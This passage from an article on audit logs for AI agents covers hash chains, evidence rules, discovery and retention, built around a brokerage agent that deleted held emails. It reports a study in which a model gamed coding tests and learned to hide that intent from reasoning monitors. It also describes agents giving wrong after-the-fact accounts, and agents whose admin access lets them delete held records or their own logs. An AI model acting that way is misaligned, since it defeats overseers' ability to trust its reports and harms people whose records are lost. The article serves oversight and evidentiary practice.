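| 2 | 02:14:09, deleted message 18204 | 3f8a | b61c |
| 3 | 02:14:10, deleted message 18205 | b61c | 90e7 |

If an administrator changes "deleted" to "read" in entry 2, a program that recalculates the entry's hash will get 27d4, which doesn't match the stored b61c. The administrator could replace the stored hash with 27d4, but entry 3 would still contain b61c. Removing entry 2 would leave a gap in the numbering, and entry 3 would refer to a hash that no remaining entry has.

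Someone who controls the whole log can defeat this check by recalculating every later hash. For 40,000 entries, a computer can do that almost instantly. Cutting off the end is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without entry 3. The remedy in *aiAuthZ* is to copy the latest hash regularly to a place where nobody can rewrite it, such as write-once storage. If an outside party holds the hash 90e7, neither a rewritten chain nor a shortened one will match it. The interval between copies matters because anyone who controls the log can still rewrite entries added since the last copy.

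If a company keeps both the log and the copied hashes, its opponent still has to trust the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says the same of logs in which nobody is supposed to change old entries. If such a log runs within the same "trust domain", others must still trust its operator. Hashes held by an outside company or a public timestamping service are more convincing. The outside party needs to receive only the hash, so the firm's emails and customer data stay private.

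A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on the log that an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, keeps about itself. Researchers left out some events and made up others, 28 in all. The hash chain detected none of them because it only protected what the harness had written. A log kept outside the harness detected all 28. The test was small, but the hash chain's failure follows from how hash chains work.

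For the brokerage, the obvious outside log is the mail server's own. The server carries out each deletion, so it can record one even if the agent's software doesn't. Comparing the two logs would expose an entry missing from one of them, provided the agent's credential can't change both. An administrator credential may well allow the agent to change both, and an agent trying to save storage has an ordinary reason to delete logs, which can be very large. The log should therefore be kept in a separate account where the agent's systems can add new entries but the agent can't edit or remove old ones.

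An intact log may still be incomplete, which affects what each side can prove. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains that one authenticated action can be enough to show that an agent broke its limits, while showing that it stayed within them requires independent records that would have captured any violation. The customer therefore needs only one authentic entry to prove that the agent opened a held mailbox and deleted an email, but the brokerage cannot use its own signed log to prove that the agent deleted nothing else.

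### Getting a log into evidence

A party that wants a federal court to consider a log must first authenticate it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, this means producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is what the party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the party can authenticate a computer-generated log by describing the process that created it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result". For example, the brokerage's mail administrator could testify about how the server records deletions.

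Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify the output of an electronic system in writing, so that nobody has to attend court just to authenticate it. The other side must have notice and a fair chance to object. Rule 902(14) does the same for copies of data, which technicians usually verify by comparing hashes. If a supplier keeps the log, the qualified person may be one of its engineers, and finding a willing one may be hard once a dispute with the supplier has begun. A deployer should therefore ask the supplier to promise certification in the contract.

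An authenticated log can still be inaccurate. If the server's clock was wrong, for example, the log can show the wrong times, and the customer could challenge its reliability.

The next possible obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which generally bars a statement made outside court if a party offers it to prove what it asserts. Under Rule 801, only a person can make such a statement. In 2015, in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, the Ninth Circuit held that a marker that Google Earth automatically placed on a satellite image was not hearsay, though a label added by a person would have been. The mail server's automatic entries resemble the marker.

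The parts of a log that people write need separate treatment. "Cut storage costs" is an order and asserts nothing, so it is unlikely to be hearsay. A records manager's note that "no hold applies" is an assertion. The customer could use the note against the brokerage, because the law treats an employee's statement about their own work as the employer's. The brokerage would need a hearsay exception to use the note in its own favour, probably the one for business records, which covers records made as a regular practice at or near the time of the events they describe. A daily log fits this exception much better than a timeline staff write for the lawsuit.

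### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Federal rulemakers have spent several years considering whether AI output needs its own evidence rule. The proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers AI output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The party would have to meet the reliability standards that Rule 702 sets for experts.

The draft evidence rule published in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments, according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) told the judiciary's senior rules committee that most people who commented thought "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 his advisory committee redrafted the rule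 to cover only artificial intelligence. The redraft would require notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The committee did not send the redraft out for comment, and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn.

As of early December 2026, Rule 707 is still a draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

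The delay matters little for ordinary log entries. The redraft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a mail server that records a deletion does none of these. Stating that a program deleted a file at 02:14:09 also takes no expertise. The rule would matter more if the brokerage offered an AI model's opinion that the missing emails were probably unimportant. Under the draft committee note, judges should consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, all questions that a party with a good log could answer.

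### The agent's own explanation

After a deletion, many people first ask the agent why it happened. As the PocketOS agent's list of broken rules showed, the answer is text generated after the event and may be wrong, even if it is fluent and apologetic.

Some models also write out reasoning before they act. That text is better evidence than a later apology, because the agent writes it before the deletion, when nobody has yet asked it to account for a mistake. It can still omit what drove the action, as Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model they were training on coding tasks learned to cheat the tests, and often wrote in its reasoning that it meant to. When they penalised reasoning that revealed this intention, the model learned to hide it and went on cheating. Anyone who read only the reasoning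 would have greatly overestimated how much its behaviour had improved.

That training experiment shows that a model can learn to omit from its output something it still does. A log that records no improper reason for a deletion is therefore weak evidence that the agent had none. The experiment does not show how often a finished product leaves something out.

The log should keep the agent's reasoning and any later explanation in separate fields from its actions, each with the time and the prompt that produced it. Investigators can then treat an explanation as a lead to check. If the agent writes that it believed a legal hold had ended, but the log shows it never opened the list of holds, the explanation is probably wrong. If the supplier still offers the same agent version, investigators can also run it several times on a copy of the system with the same instructions. If it deletes held email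 in most runs, the instructions or permissions were probably at fault. A single run with no such deletions proves little, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run.

The evidence rules offer less protection against an agent's misleading explanation of what it did. An administrator might testify, "I asked the agent, and it told me it had only removed duplicates." According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, argues that no rule squarely prevents non-expert witnesses from repeating what an AI told them. He would extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements, which would exclude some and admit others under the existing exceptions. Furman reports a different view, that hearsay is probably the wrong framework because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's approach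 is better for the administrator's testimony, because Rule 707 would apply only if the agent's remark amounted to expert opinion. For now, a judge can exclude such testimony under Rule 403 if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

A deployer should be careful about passing on an agent's explanation of what happened. If the brokerage sends it to the customer as its own account, a court may treat the words as the brokerage's, and the brokerage will have to explain any error in them.

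### Disclosing AI agents used in discovery

Parties also use AI to search and sort the documents they exchange in a lawsuit. Whether they must tell each other about it came up in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado. Archie Morgan, who was representing himself in a discrimination suit against his former employer, V2X, had apparently put some of the company's confidential documents into an AI tool. When V2X asked which tool, Morgan replied that his choice of software was work product, meaning material prepared for litigation that the other side normally can't demand.

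On 30 March, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that work-product protection can cover a self-represented person's use of AI, and that sending material to an AI company does not automatically waive that protection. But she gave Morgan ten days to name the tool he had used, because he had not shown that the name would reveal his strategy and V2X needed it to find out whether its information was at risk. She also barred both sides from putting confidential information into an AI platform unless the provider's contract forbids it to train on the material, restricts disclosure to others and lets the user delete everything on request. A party that uses such a platform must keep written proof of those terms.

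The ruling concerned a tool, and Braswell ordered Morgan to name it only because confidential material had probably been entered into it. ComplexDiscovery's *When agents act* tries to extend her reasoning to AI agents that review documents by themselves. It argues that if an agent's decisions materially affect which documents the other side receives, a party should disclose the agent at the planning conference required by Rule 26(f) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Earlier practice goes against this proposal. The article acknowledges that courts have generally let each party choose its own review method, and have declined to order more disclosure about predictive coding, an older form of machine learning, than co-operation and proportionality require.

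The case for disclosure is stronger if the agent can delete or change the documents it reviews. Rule 26(f) already requires the parties to discuss preserving evidence, and an agent with that access creates a preservation problem whatever its role in the review. Giving it a read-only copy would remove most of the problem.

Experts have less privacy in their AI prompts. In a Connecticut case against Shell, the Conservation Law Foundation's expert, Naomi Oreskes, used AI tools to select documents for closer study. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that the judge treated her prompts as part of her method and therefore open to discovery. An expert who uses an agent to reconstruct the brokerage's deletion should keep the prompts and expect to hand them over.

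Under *Morgan*, if a review agent's log quotes the opponent's confidential documents, the duty to delete that information may conflict with the need to show what the agent did. Logging document numbers and hashes instead of text mostly avoids the conflict.

### Logs as evidence against their owner

A lawyer might object that a detailed log helps the other side. The brokerage's log would show that the agent used an administrator credential, that nobody approved the deletions and that no program checked for holds. Courts are willing to order disclosure on a large scale. In December 2025 the judge in the OpenAI copyright litigation ordered the company to produce millions of logs of prompts and answers, with references to users anonymised, according to K&L Gates' *Is AI Generated Content Discoverable* (2026). She thought anonymisation and protective orders could deal with the privacy concerns.

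The objection has some force, because the duty to preserve evidence generally doesn't require anyone to create it. A company doesn't commit spoliation by keeping only a sparse log before any dispute, but it may if it deletes a detailed log once a dispute is foreseeable.

But the brokerage would gain little by having no log. Its staff would still have to answer questions under oath about the credential and the missing checks, and the SEC need not prove fault to establish a breach. A log could also help the firm by showing that the agent chose emails by size across the whole company rather than singling out the two employees in the lawsuit, which is good evidence against intent to deprive. It would list the recipients of the 6,000 held emails, making the search for copies faster and cheaper. Without a log, the customer could suggest that the purge was targeted, and the firm could only deny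 it. Prosecutors also now have instructions to ask whether a company can reconstruct what its AI did.

Personal data is a better reason to limit what a log copies. An agent that works on mailboxes handles names, health details and private disputes, and a log that copies them creates another store for thieves to attack and for the company to search when someone requests erasure. Most legal questions can be answered from a log that shows only which record was involved and what happened to it.

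When the log must include the contents, *aiAuthZ* describes a way to remove them later without breaking the hash chain. The log encrypts the sensitive text and calculates each entry's hash from a fingerprint of the text rather than from the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted text and adds an entry recording the deletion. This may not fully satisfy the GDPR, because an email address or employee number left in the row can still identify someone. Clearing the text also destroys evidence, so the system must not do it to entries under a legal hold.

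### How long to keep a log

The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the deployer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Article 12 does not require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection.

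These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Annex III includes recruitment, so the duties would cover an agent that screens job applications in Europe. They would probably not cover an agent that only tidies storage, even if it could delete all of a company's records.

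Keeping logs for six months is too short for many disputes about lost records. A customer whose order record lost its time stamp may not discover this for years, and New York allows six years for most contract claims. A sensible minimum is the remaining time the company had to keep the affected record, plus the time allowed for claims about it. For a month-old business email at the brokerage, the remaining retention period alone is nearly three years.

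Only part of the log needs to be kept that long. The fields in the table take up little space and, if designed carefully, contain little personal data. Prompts, written reasoning and copies of documents are bulkier and more sensitive, so a company might delete them after a year unless a dispute is foreseeable. The program that deletes them should first check for legal holds, and the agent being logged should not be able to run it.
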